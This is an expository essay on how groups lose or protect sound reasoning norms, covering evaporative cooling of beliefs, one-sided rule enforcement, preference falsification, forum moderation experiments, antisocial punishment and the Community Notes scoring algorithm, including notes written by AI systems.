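Departures can change what a group believes as well as how well it argues. Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) asks why some groups become more fanatical after events seem to prove them wrong. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. People who gave away their property to prepare for the end of the world, for example, cannot bear to think they were mistaken, so they believe more strongly.

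Yudkowsky suggests that a group's membership may change when a prophecy fails. The members who already had doubts are likely to leave first, and they were the ones restraining the others. He compares this to the way physicists cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape from a trap, which lowers the average energy of those left behind.

Suppose five members of a sect are 60% confident in its leader and five are 90% confident, an average of 75%. The leader's prediction fails, and everyone's confidence drops by 10 points. The five who are now at 50% leave, and the other five are at 80%, so the sect's average confidence has risen even though every member's confidence fell. The remaining members now hear only from one another, which may make them more extreme.

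The two explanations predict different things about individuals. If cognitive dissonance is at work, the people who stay should be more confident than they were before. On Yudkowsky's account, they need not be. Asking the same people before and after the failure would separate the explanations, but he relies on stories:

- A member of the flying-saucer group in *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, walked out as soon as the saucers failed to land.
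- After followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many left with him. The institute that carries on her work is reportedly more fanatical than the original circle.
- On a mailing list that Yudkowsky belonged to, a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, and the list moved to the left.

The mailing list fits his account best because its membership visibly changed. The saucer group, the best-known reported case of a group growing stronger after a failure, is a doubtful example. In 2025 Thomas Kelly argued from newly opened archives that its leader had recanted and that the group had soon dissolved, contrary to what the book reported.

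The departure of doubters doesn't explain every case. After a court sentenced the leader of an American polygamous sect to life in prison, the sect adopted even stricter rules, yet only about 1% of its members reportedly left. If a group averages 75% confidence and 1% of its members leave, those departures alone cannot raise the average above 76%, even if those who left had no confidence at all.

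Yudkowsky concludes that a group should wait to expel a dissenter until well after it first feels justified in doing so, because once the most extreme dissenter has gone, the next most extreme looks like the oddity. He thinks an articulate troublemaker does some good, since people with milder disagreements no longer stand out. Asch's line-judging experiments support this last point. Even a dissenter whose answers were worse than the majority's made it easier for others to resist the majority.

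This advice is in tension with his later complaint that forums are too slow to exclude people. The advice and the complaint are compatible if a group can tell someone who argues badly from someone who argues well for an unpopular view. Groups often confuse the two kinds of people, and how moderators handle that confusion is part of the problem of enforcement.

### Rules that apply only to the other side

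Members may also stay but stop obeying the rules. *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* explains why using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. If two factions on the committee disagree about a drug, each can quote the other fairly or misquote it to win votes. In each cell of the table, the first number is your faction's payoff and the second is the other faction's.

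| | They quote fairly | They misquote |
|---|---|---|
| You quote fairly | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You misquote | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two sides in an argument each choose whether to quote the other fairly. If your opponent quotes you fairly, you get 5 points by misquoting them and 3 by quoting them fairly. If they misquote you, you get 2 by misquoting and 0 by quoting fairly. Either way you do better by misquoting, so both sides misquote and get 2 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If each side gives up 0.1 points to have somebody enforce fair quotation, both quote fairly and get 2.9 each instead of 2.

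The bargain depends on the enforcer treating both sides alike. If the chair punishes your misquotations and ignores theirs, you get -0.1 and they get 4.9, after subtracting 0.1 from each side for enforcement. You would be better off with no rule, so you have good reason to break it or try to abolish it.

Enforcement does not have to be completely one-sided for this to happen. Extending Yudkowsky's example, let q be the share of occasions on which the other side misquotes you and gets away with it, while you always have to be fair. Your average payoff is

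3 × (1 − q) − 0.1 = 2.9 − 3q

Your payoff under the rule is above 2, the payoff without any rule, only if q is below 0.3. At q = 0.1 you get 2.6, so you are better off tolerating some unfairness. At q = 0.5 you get 1.4 and are better off without the rule, while the other side gets 3.9 and will wonder why you object.

People act on their estimate of q. If q is really 0.1 but you think it is 0.35, you will expect only 1.85 and abandon a bargain that was giving you 2.6. Yudkowsky worries that social media show people endless examples of the other side's misconduct and little from any other point of view. He saw a warning sign in a prospective juror in a fraud trial who promised to be fair "to one side but not the other."

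Yudkowsky accepts that someone can consistently believe conduct is wrong whoever does it and still refuse to punish their own side until their opponents punish theirs. In 2017 some Democrats feared that if they forced out one of their senators over sexual misconduct, Republicans would not do the same and would gain control of the Senate. Then some Republican voters in Alabama stayed at home, which let a Democrat win a Senate seat. Yudkowsky advises against assuming too early that the other side will cheat.

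A group can make it easier to see that its rules are applied impartially by choosing rules that members can check without knowing whose argument it is. For example, anyone can compare a quotation with the original or check whether one step follows from another. A rule against "unhelpful" remarks is more likely to raise suspicions of bias, even if the chair applies it honestly.

The game describes how people treat each other in public better than it describes how they reason privately. Yudkowsky points out that sound reasoning would be worth having even for someone entirely alone. If you accept bad arguments for your side because the other faction does the same, you gain nothing and end up with false beliefs. A member who has given up on a biased chair can therefore still check their own arguments.

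Yudkowsky supports this account with stories and invented payoffs, not data. Fischbacher and Gächter found that people cooperate roughly as much as others do, which lends the account some support, because members who see opponents break a rule unpunished should then follow it less themselves. But their study had no biased enforcer, so the claim that unequal penalties lead to general disobedience remains a plausible guess.

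### How silence spreads

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. This protects the speaker but misleads everyone else, because people judge what a group thinks from what its members say. Each doubter then believes that few others share their doubts, and has more reason to keep quiet. Kuran used the idea to explain why the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many of their opponents. A great many people had wanted change, but few had known how many others did.

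People who hide a view also hide their reasons for it. In time the reasons drop out of discussion, and new members never hear them. These members may sincerely accept what earlier members only pretended to believe, so the group can eventually lose the doubts it once concealed.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much such situations can depend on a single person. His example was a riot, but it applies equally well to people who doubt a dosing table. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before they will. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

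If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still speaks, but nobody is willing to speak second, so the other 99 stay silent. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. An observer would conclude that everyone in the first group doubted the table and almost nobody in the second did, although the two groups are nearly identical.

A small penalty can have the same effect. If the chair's temper raises everybody's threshold by 1, the lowest threshold becomes 1, so nobody speaks.

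Granovetter chose thresholds that make the group as fragile as possible. Suppose instead that five people would speak alone and the other 95 have thresholds from 1 to 95. If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, all 100 still speak, because the first five speakers are enough to meet either threshold. A group is much safer with several members willing to object alone than with only one.

Experiments support the idea behind thresholds but have not tested the whole chain. The effect of a single ally in Asch's experiments suggests that many people's thresholds are low when little is at stake. Psychology professors who feared attacks and ostracism were often reluctant to share their views on taboo conclusions, so thresholds are probably higher where speaking out is risky. But nobody can observe thresholds directly, and a theorist can always choose them afterwards to fit the outcome.

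A group can find out how much disagreement its members are hiding by asking them the same question twice, once anonymously and once in an open meeting. If 30 of 100 doctors say anonymously that they doubt a dosing table but only one says so in the meeting, the table has far less support than the meeting made it seem. Telling everyone the anonymous result may be enough to start people talking, because each of the 30 learns that 29 others share the doubt.

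## Enforcement and its own errors

A group can slow the decay of its norms by making sure that breaking them has consequences. If a committee member misquotes a trial report, the others can point to the rule about quotations, reply with the correct wording, or vote against the argument. If it keeps happening, the chair can strike out the remark or remove the member from the committee. But people can also use these measures against a member who is right, which protects the group's error.

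### Stating the rules

People who run online forums disagree about whether it helps to post rules. Some worry that rules put newcomers off, and others doubt that abusive people take any notice. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, described an experiment that tested both concerns on r/science, a Reddit forum with 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. A scientific journal published the full study in 2019.

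For 29 days, Matias randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions of research papers would open with a message. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* gives the wording of the message, which warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off-topic, and said they encouraged respectful discussion. The moderators did not know which discussions had the message.

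Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of writing a comment that moderators kept. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and the number of newcomers' comments by 70%. These averages imply that for every 100 newcomers' comments without the message, there would be 170 with it, and moderators would keep about 104 instead of 53 and remove about 66 instead of 47. The discussions gained many more acceptable comments, but the moderators probably had more work.

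The software recorded only people who commented, so Matias could not tell whether the message changed how people behaved or who commented. The experiment also measured whether comments followed the rules, not whether discussions became more accurate.

A message alone may do little. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven kinds of message as they entered a simulated news feed. Some messages described how other people behave or what they approve of. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The r/science message may have worked better because it appeared in the discussion and moderators actually removed comments, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

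### Keeping a norm through a flood of newcomers

Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, used to fill with inexperienced students every September. In the 1990s the internet provider America Online gave its customers access, and newcomers began arriving all year round. Regulars complained of an "Eternal September" that ruined their groups.

Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, studied a community that seems to have escaped this. NoSleep is a Reddit forum for horror stories where everyone must comment as if the stories were true, so even praising the writing breaks the rule. In May 2014 Reddit began subscribing every new user to NoSleep automatically, and the forum's membership grew from about 240,000 to over 2 million in a year, according to the Community Data Science Collective's piece of the same title.

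The researchers interviewed 12 members and moderators, who gave three main reasons why the norm survived:

- The moderators were strict and consistent. They agreed on their decisions in a private forum.
- Ordinary members voted down comments that broke the rule until Reddit hid them, which they called "burying".
- Software caught obvious violations, reminded people of the rules as they began to type, and limited each writer to one story a day.

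The moderators tightened the rules to control newcomers, which annoyed experienced writers, and one of them now contributes less. The researchers found only one former member to interview, so they may have missed people who left because of the growth or the rules. They also cite studies of Wikipedia in which editors were less likely to contribute again after others undid their work. Evidence about exclusion is even more limited. Forums do not ban people at random, so it is hard to know what a banned member would have contributed.

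NoSleep's members enforce a norm that doesn't promote accuracy, since it forbids asking whether a story is true. The same methods could preserve a norm that junior doctors never contradict the chair. Groups also adopt rules for reasons other than solving a problem. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 40 leaders of online communities and found that they had adopted some rules to make their communities look legitimate or to set them apart from similar ones.

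### When votes measure agreement

Voting lets thousands of people share the work of enforcement, but a voter may be judging a comment's conclusion instead of its argument. Suppose 100 people vote for or against each comment, and 70 of them hold the majority view. The table shows the chance that a voter votes for a comment.

| | Comment supports the reader's view | Comment opposes it |
|---|---|---|
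| Good argument | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bad argument | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A good argument for the minority view gets 70 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.8 = 45 upvotes and 55 downvotes. A bad argument for the majority view gets 70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.1 = 45 upvotes and 55 downvotes. Every reader took quality into account, but the site treats the two comments the same. A downvote also comes without a reason, so the author cannot tell whether readers found a mistake or disliked the conclusion.

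### Moderators and their friends

Moderators can read an argument before judging it, but their friendships and opinions can bias them. Matias also studied how Reddit users talk about moderation. Members who complain about moderators call them oligarchs. Moderators describe themselves as unpaid workers when they complain to the company, and describe a civic duty when they explain their effort to themselves.

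In *Discourse Norms*, a LessWrong member called Davis argues that when established members are unkind to a newcomer with unusual ideas, moderators should restrain the attackers but often act against the newcomer instead. Davis says they do this because the attackers are their friends or hold the popular view. Davis accepts that a group of friends may run a forum this way, but thinks a forum open to the public should not.

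One reader asked why anyone should reject Yudkowsky's advice that forums must defend themselves against bad contributors. Davis answered that Yudkowsky had seen a mailing list fail because it allowed too much foolish discussion, but that the first version of LessWrong declined because petty criticism drove away its best writers. Its votes were also unreliable because one person had used several accounts to influence them.

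Other readers doubted that moderators could follow Davis's advice. One pointed out that cranks look just like confused newcomers, and people protecting a norm look just like bullies. Davis had also said moderators should ban Nazis "and the like" outright, and several readers thought an annoyed moderator could stretch that phrase to cover almost anyone. Davis replied that in practice it had never been hard to tell an extremist from somebody merely unpopular.

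They also disagreed about which criticism is petty. One reader described a writer who supports a claim with a single example and complains of nitpicking when a critic shows that the example is false, although the claim now has no support. Others argued that trivial objections are easy to write and that votes reward them. They thought a forum suffers more from losing a few of its best writers than from losing many mediocre ones.

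Both sides rely on memories of a few forums, and both may be right, since a forum can tolerate bad arguments for popular views while punishing good arguments for unpopular ones. Either way, it is useful to follow Davis's proposal that a moderator who is quarrelling with a member leave decisions about that member to someone else. On the hospital committee, the chair wrote the dosing table, so another member should decide whether the pharmacist's objection is out of order.

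### Rules about tone

Civility rules are easy to misuse, because almost any criticism can sound rude to the person it concerns. Suppose the pharmacist writes, "This table is dangerous, and whoever wrote it can't have read the trial." The committee can fairly object to the second half as a personal attack. But if the chair deletes the whole message to keep the discussion polite, nobody learns that the table gives twice the correct dose, and the chair has broken the rule that nobody may stop another person from stating a view.

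The chair could instead ask her to remove the insult and resend the message, so that the committee still gets her objection. Reddit similarly lets newcomers to NoSleep correct a post that broke a rule and resubmit it.

A group can also check whether its moderators treat rudeness evenly. Suppose half of all rude messages criticise the chair, but the moderators removed 20 rude messages and 18 of them criticised the chair. If the moderators chose without regard to content, 18 or more of the 20 would criticise the chair about once in 5,000 times. The group can make this check without proving what a moderator was thinking about a particular message.

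### Punishing people who cooperate

In the Zurich experiments, students mostly penalised free riders, and contributions rose. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a similar game in fixed groups. Each penalty point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

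| City | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Penalties raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of these, and made no significant difference in the other five. The explanation is antisocial punishment, the researchers' term for penalising someone who gave as much as you did or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities students penalised generous members as harshly as free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90).

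Revenge is a likely motive. Penalties were anonymous, as in Zurich, but students could guess that they came from the generous members. Students who had just been penalized handed out more antisocial punishment in the next round. Some may also have resented people who made them look selfish, or disapproved of anyone who behaved differently from the rest.

Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging and the rule of law is weaker. Sixteen groups of students are too few to show that these conditions cause antisocial punishment, and a few dozen undergraduates may not be typical of their country.

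Members of a forum can take revenge in the same way. If somebody corrects a misquotation and the person who made it then votes down the corrector's next ten posts, fewer people will correct misquotations. Herrmann and colleagues think their results give one reason why modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state. Making correction a moderator's job keeps members from leaving it to one another and protects them from retaliation, but it gives more power to moderators, who may be biased.

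### Scoring notes by agreement across camps

Another approach is to keep the votes but correct them for people's loyalties. In the voting example, the good argument from the minority side won 30% of the majority camp and 80% of the minority camp, while the bad argument from the majority side won 60% and 10%. If the two camps count equally, the good argument wins by an average of 55% to 35%.

Community Notes, a system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), applies a similar idea to corrections. Volunteers write notes about posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, explain the scoring. An algorithm predicts the rating that person u will give note n:

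predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is how favourably people rate notes in general.
- i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- f_u and f_n stand for the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers it.
- i_n is the helpfulness that remains once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

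The algorithm estimates viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without anyone labeling the raters as left or right. People who tend to like the same notes get similar numbers. The algorithm chooses values that bring its predictions close to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on scores is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so a note gets little credit for support that viewpoint can explain. A note that scores 0.40 or more counts as helpful, one that scores −0.08 or less counts as not helpful, and one in between needs more ratings.

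Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives a convenient form of the score. Count a helpful rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Subtract what the rater's generosity and viewpoint predict, and average what is left. If the note has k ratings,

score = average left over × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

Suppose two notes each get 20 ratings, 18 of them "helpful". For simplicity, let every rater's viewpoint be +1 or −1, and let μ + i_u be 0.3 for everyone.

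| | "Helpful" from the + camp | "Helpful" from the − camp | Note's viewpoint | Average left over | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Bridging note | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

A rater in the + camp gives the one-sided note 1. Generosity explains 0.3 of that rating and viewpoint explains 0.5, which leaves 0.2 for the note's score. A rater in the − camp gives the same note 0. Generosity and viewpoint alone predict 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for that rater, which also leaves 0.2. A plain vote would treat the one-sided note and the bridging note alike, but X would show only the bridging one.

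After 10 ratings in the same proportions, the bridging note was also still hidden, with a score of 0.6 × 10 ÷ 18.97 = 0.32. Laprevotte points out that a favourable rating can even lower the score. If one more person rates the bridging note "somewhat helpful", that rating counts as only 0.2 after subtracting 0.3, and the score falls from 0.414 to 0.407.

### What the notes achieve, and how late

Wojcik and colleagues tested the system by randomly showing Twitter users misleading posts with or without notes. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the older rule, which required 84% of ratings to be favourable. The researchers used that survey to choose between algorithms, so the 41% figure is probably too high. In a new survey in April 2022, the chosen notes reduced agreement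 by about 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Studies that Laprevotte summarises found that a note also reduces later resharing of a post by 45% to 62%. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

The main weakness of Community Notes is delay. X shows about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. In earlier studies, notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note halves the resharing that remains, it prevents only about 10% of the total. In July 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive a Community Note*,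 2026). These messages could reach people who saw a post before its note appeared.

Many good notes lack only enough ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed every main test except the score. A third had good enough ratings but too few of them, and many older notes had stopped attracting ratings after a day.

Laprevotte proposes also showing a note when the evidence for it is stronger, on eight measures, than the evidence for at least five notes X has already shown. Run on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had shown. It also made dishonest promotion easier: five accounts working together succeeded with 18% of the notes they targeted, up from 4% under the existing system. But a single account trying to suppress a note succeeded only 6% of the time, down from 24%.

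### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes, but people's ratings still determine which ones appear. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers the first seven months. AI systems wrote 7.4% of the notes in that period, and 18.0% of the AI-written notes appeared, compared with 8.9% of those written by people.

AI's share then grew quickly. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, while using only 22% of the ratings. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than before AI writers began. Human and AI writers partly cover different posts, since 42% of posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people.

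The company trains its AI writer on notes that people have rated helpful. Other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject, and delete submitted notes that are doing badly. This saves volunteers' time, but it also rewards the writer for avoiding subjects on which the two camps never agree. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta, who studies election rumours, reports that X itself runs the six AI accounts that write most of the AI notes. Volunteers still choose which notes appear, but the company increasingly determines which notes they can choose from.

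### True notes that one side rejects

The formula contains no term for whether a note is true. If everyone in one camp rates a note helpful and no one in the other does, its score can never exceed 0.2 with equal camps and the generosity used above, however many people rate it. DiResta describes claims in 2026 that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The state's governor, law enforcement and the Associated Press all disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems proposed notes, but the raters approved none of the notes.

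Wojcik and colleagues deliberately accepted this kind of failure because they thought showing a poor note would do more harm than withholding a good one, which is a judgement about inductive risk. The opposite error, showing a false note that both camps like, is also possible, although the accuracy of the vaccine notes suggests that it is uncommon on that subject.

The algorithm also places everyone on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X keeps one number per person to avoid fitting noise. If a dispute divides people along some other line, a note could win support from both camps the algorithm identifies and still be one-sided. Coordinated raters are another risk. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted.

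The gaps are largest where people disagree most. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, found that 93.1% of the false claims it tracked about the November 2026 American elections had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). So a missing note is almost no evidence that such a post is true. Even if X never put notes on true posts, a missing note would lower the odds that the post is false by only about 7%. A reader who thought the post was 50% likely to be false should still think it 48% likely.
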